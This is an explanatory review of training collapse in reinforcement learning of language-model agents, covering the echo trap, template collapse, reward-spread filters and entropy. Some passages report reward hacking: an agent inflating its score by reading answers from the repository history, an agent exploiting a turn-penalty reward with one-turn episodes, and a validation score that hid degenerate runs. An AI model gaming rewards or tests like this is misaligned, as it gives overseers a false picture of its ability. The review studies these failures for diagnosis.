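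- **WebShop:** The model searches an online shop and buys a product that matches a request.

Training ran for up to 200 rounds, each with 16 attempts at each of 8 starting situations. Agents trained on Bandit and Sokoban improved at first and then collapsed, while those trained on WebShop kept improving. PPO took longer to collapse than GRPO on Bandit and Sokoban, but GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake, probably because the slippery ice makes returns hard for PPO's critic to predict.

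At the start of Bandit training, the model gave varied reasons for its choices. By step 150, it wrote nearly identical sentences saying it would pick Dragon, with no real justification. Wang and colleagues call this the "echo trap", in which the model trains on its own text and phrases that earned reward replace the others. Dragon is the better arm, so these examples show a loss of reasoning rather than the model getting stuck on a poor action.

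The table shows when the measurements changed.

| Task | Reward spread (PPO) | Mean reward (PPO) | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Falls sharply at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Spikes at step 90 |
| Bandit | Lowest around step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Spikes at step 170 |
| Sokoban | Collapses near step 10 | Collapses near step 10 | Spikes at step 110 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reward spread gives early warning and that a spike in the gradient norm marks the point after which recovery is unlikely. The Frozen Lake results fit this best, with a warning 50 steps ahead. In Sokoban, reward spread gave no warning, and the spike came about 100 steps after the reward collapsed.

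In the Bandit figures, the low point in reward spread at step 70 may mean only that the agent preferred the safe arm, Phoenix, for a while before it switched to the better one, Dragon. An agent that always picks Phoenix has a reward spread of zero, and one that always picks Dragon has a spread of 0.43. Once the agent always picks Dragon, all of the spread is reward noise, so only 1% of groups of 16 would be silent even though every answer is the same.

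Entropy declined smoothly in the successful GRPO run on Frozen Lake, but it rose suddenly or changed erratically when GRPO collapsed on Bandit and Sokoban, so there was no single warning pattern.

### Remedies for the echo trap

The main remedy for collapse was to train only on the prompts with the widest reward spread. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping the top 75% of prompts delayed collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it. GRPO benefited less. Wang and colleagues also removed the KL penalty and raised PPO's upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%. Both changes improved peak performance and delayed collapse.

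The model could still learn little in a stable run. With all the remedies, the small model solved 20.3% of Sokoban puzzles and 21.8% of Frozen Lake tasks. Supervised training on 1,000 solutions found by a search program reached 74.6% and 23%, respectively. On Sokoban at least, a lack of good examples seems to have limited the agent more than instability did.

### Varied text that ignores the question

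The successor study, by Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found a failure that entropy misses. In "template collapse", a model's reasoning looks varied on any one prompt but hardly depends on which prompt it is. If X is the prompt and Z the reasoning, then

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X).

The total variety of reasoning, measured by the entropy H(Z), is the sum of the mutual information, which is the part that depends on the prompt, and the entropy within each prompt. If a model uses the same ten stock arguments, all equally likely, on each of eight equally likely prompts, the entropy within a prompt is 2.3 nats and the mutual information is zero. If each prompt had its own ten arguments, the entropy within a prompt would still be 2.3 nats, but the mutual information would be 2.1 nats.

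One way to estimate mutual information is to compute how probable each piece of reasoning would be under every prompt in the batch, then check whether the prompt that actually produced it gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts, guessing would be right 1.56% of the time. Across runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and filters, the best such measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. That still leaves most of the differences between runs unexplained.

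*RAGEN-2* attributes the problem to low reward spread. As the spread shrinks, so does the reward's gradient, but the gradients of the KL penalty and entropy bonus stay the same size, so they dominate the update on low-spread prompts. The gradient norm can therefore look healthy even when the reward contributes almost nothing to it. The paper also claims that these two terms push the model towards templates, answers that depend little on the prompt. This is more convincing for the entropy bonus than for the KL penalty, which pulls the model towards the starting model. The starting model's answers depend on the prompt, so the penalty should preserve some of that dependence.

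The best evidence comes from a Sokoban experiment in which researchers sorted prompts by reward spread at each step and trained four separate models, each on one quarter of the prompts. The two models trained on the widest spreads solved 21.1% and 19.5% of puzzles, while the other two solved 10.7% and 11.0%. Entropy was 2.02 for the model trained on the widest spreads and 1.87 for the one trained on the narrowest, so it would hardly have helped identify which model had failed.

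An improved filter raised PPO's peak success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%. But it lowered GRPO's success on Frozen Lake by 5 points in one setting, because all prompts had similar reward spreads and the filter discarded useful data. In tests that varied the randomness of Frozen Lake's ice, the filter still helped at up to 50% randomness but not at 80 to 100%, where the reward spread was mostly noise.

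### Have others found the same signs?

In *EvoTrainer*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) reran both filters on agents that repair real software. A four-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO solved 25.5% of tasks without either filter, 29.9% with the first and 30.0% with the second. For a nine-billion-parameter model, the figures were 32.8%, 32.9% and 35.7%. Each result comes from one random seed, but the filters seem to help outside the original laboratory.

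There is less independent evidence for the warning signs. *TSR* (2026) used them to monitor training on Sokoban and reported smoothly falling entropy and no gradient spikes. None of those runs collapsed, so they couldn't test whether the signs predict a collapse. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey, attributes collapse over many turns to a rival cause, "void turns", in which the model produces neither a usable tool call nor an answer. According to the survey, removing episodes that contain void turns stabilises training.

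### A coding agent whose score kept rising

*EvoTrainer* is a system in which a language model reads training logs and proposes changes, and people approve the expensive steps. Its records include a version of the four-billion-parameter coding agent that looked successful by its validation score, which rose from 29.7% to 33.3% of tasks solved between steps 75 and 125. Over the same period, the average episode grew from about 36 turns to 76.

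Chen and colleagues count a run as degenerate if the agent gives up within three turns without editing anything, fails without making any edit, or takes more than 60 turns and earns no reward for correctness. The number of degenerate runs rose from 23 at the start of training to 194 at step 125. Mean training reward had also fallen, from 0.59 to 0.45, so the validation score was misleading.

They rejected this version, so we don't know whether its score would have fallen later. The version they kept solved slightly fewer tasks, 31.5%. They also call the failure an echo trap, but these episodes grew longer, whereas reasoning in *RAGEN* grew shorter. Length alone therefore can't identify the trap. In *RAGEN-2*, reasoning became shorter even in a Sokoban run with the helpful filter.

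A later attempt to discourage long episodes shows how silent groups can result from a bad reward. The researchers multiplied the reward for correctness by

1 − 0.3 × (turns used / turns allowed).

In a version that gave partial credit for correctness, the average episode shrank from 36.5 turns to one by step 175. The share of tasks solved fell from 24.7% to zero, and silent groups rose from 27% to 97%. Yet the average correctness score rose from 0.83 to 0.91, presumably because an unrepaired program already passes most of its tests. A control version without the multiplier did not collapse.

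Comparing returns explains the result. If the limit is 100 turns, a one-turn episode with a correctness score of 0.91 has a return of 0.907, while a complete repair that takes 36 turns has a return of 0.892. The complete repair has the higher return only if it takes fewer than 31 turns. The problem was the reward itself, though someone who saw only the silent groups might have widened the reward spread instead.

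Two other cases show why people need to read the episodes. A nine-billion-parameter agent appeared to solve 48.8% of tasks, but it was looking up the answers in the repository's history. Without access to that history, it solved 31.0%. In a separate programming task, 352 of 700 sampled answers earned zero because they hit the length limit before they were complete. When reward is stuck at zero, Verma therefore recommends checking the answer extractor and format rules as well as the spread within groups.

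### Too much supervised training

A model can also enter reinforcement learning with little variety left in its outputs. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on worked programming solutions for 1 to 5.8 passes through the data. They then trained each version with GRPO for the same 400 steps, using groups of eight. The table gives averages over three seeds for three of the five versions.

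| Passes through the data | Entropy before GRPO | Success on one attempt before GRPO | Peak chance of a success in ten attempts during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

Developers usually start reinforcement learning from the version with the highest success rate, but here that version was the worst choice. The gap was smaller in a more thorough test after training, where the chance of at least one success in ten attempts was 59.7% for the first version and 55.3% for the last. All five versions had become worse than they were before GRPO.

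In one run of the most heavily trained version, the success rate on a single attempt fell to 2.0% at step 200. At that rate, the formula gives a silent-group share of 85%. Aphale and Liu calculated this figure from the average success rate on 40 test problems and did not count silent groups in the training logs. If the training prompts had the same average success rate but differed in difficulty, the true share would be higher. In the extreme case, where the model always solves 2% of prompts and never solves the rest, every group is silent.

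Silent groups help explain why this model recovered slowly, but not why it got worse. At its starting success rate, only 19% of groups would have been silent, and a silent group has no gradient, so it can't push the policy towards wrong answers. The model also wasn't completely stuck, since its chance of a success in ten attempts recovered from 17.6% at step 200 to 33.1% at step 400.

A second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, started with success rates of 35% to 41%, so at most about 3% of its groups would have been silent. All four versions trained with GRPO improved slightly. This supports the idea that very low success rates are dangerous, although the two models also differ in other ways.

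### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below are tendencies, and more than one cause can be at work in a run.

| Measurement | Noisy gradients | Early commitment | Too little difference in reward | Reward for the wrong behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | Fluctuates or drifts | Rises, then levels off at different values in different runs | Flat from the start | Rises while the designer's own test stalls or falls |
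| Reward spread per prompt | Often wide, partly from reward noise | Shrinks as the agent settles | Near zero from the start | Wide at first, then narrow once every attempt uses the exploit |
| Silent groups | Few, unless payoffs are rare | Increase during training | Common from the start | Increase late, at a high reward |
| Policy entropy | No steady trend | Falls before reward levels off | Can stay high | Usually falls as the exploit takes over |
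| Gradient norm | Large, but half-batches disagree | Small after the agent commits | Small, apart from penalties and bonuses | Normal until the exploit dominates |
| Length and repetition | No fixed pattern | The same action or phrase recurs | Failures can remain varied | Shift towards whatever earns most |
| Intervention that would confirm it | Use more samples per update from a saved checkpoint, with the same step size | Force exploration, with importance weights | Widen the reward gaps without changing their order, or start episodes nearer the goal | Compare the returns, then correct the reward and retrain |

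Timing distinguishes some of the columns. Commitment during this run can't have caused silent groups at step 1, though earlier supervised training may have. Early commitment and a bad reward can look the same in every log, and only the comparison of returns distinguishes them.

### Is falling entropy a cause or a symptom?

A low-entropy policy rarely samples alternatives, so falling entropy can directly cause an agent to get stuck. Jordan and colleagues' failed runs had low entropy, which fits this explanation. Across Aphale and Liu's 15 Qwen runs, entropy before GRPO had a rank correlation of +0.69 with peak performance. Aphale and Liu also cite a 2025 study by Cui and colleagues, which found that a model's initial entropy determines how far reinforcement learning can improve it.

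Entropy also falls when learning goes well. *ECHO* (2026) trained agents to identify a hidden answer by asking questions, and gave each turn separate credit. These agents ended with lower entropy than agents trained with ordinary GRPO (0.171 against 0.663), but they solved more episodes (66.1% against 17.1%) and their questions remained varied.

Other evidence suggests that changes in entropy can be a by-product of another fault. PyTorch's guide *Things to consider when debugging RL* describes abrupt changes as "usually downstream" of problems such as the learning rate or a bug. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) studied agents whose entropy collapsed and then rose sharply. It attributes the rise to the network representing correct and wrong episodes similarly, so that making the wrong ones less likely also makes the correct ones less likely.

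The strongest test is to raise entropy and see whether learning recovers. Aphale and Liu tried this with label smoothing, which trains the model to give every token a little probability. Before GRPO, it raised success on a single attempt to 60%, the highest in the study, but during GRPO the chance of at least one success in ten attempts peaked at only 21.4%. A lack of reward spread can't explain this, since under 2% of groups would have had identical rewards at the start. Razin and colleagues and Qu and colleagues tried entropy bonuses on language models, and these didn't help either.

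In Chung and colleagues' bandit experiments, by contrast, forced exploration did get the agent unstuck, probably because random choices among a few arms soon include the best one, whereas random tokens mostly produce useless text. The failed attempts are therefore evidence against adding indiscriminate randomness, but they don't rule out lost variety as a cause. A fairer test would restore plausible alternatives, for example by mixing in answers from an earlier, more varied checkpoint and correcting for this with importance weights.
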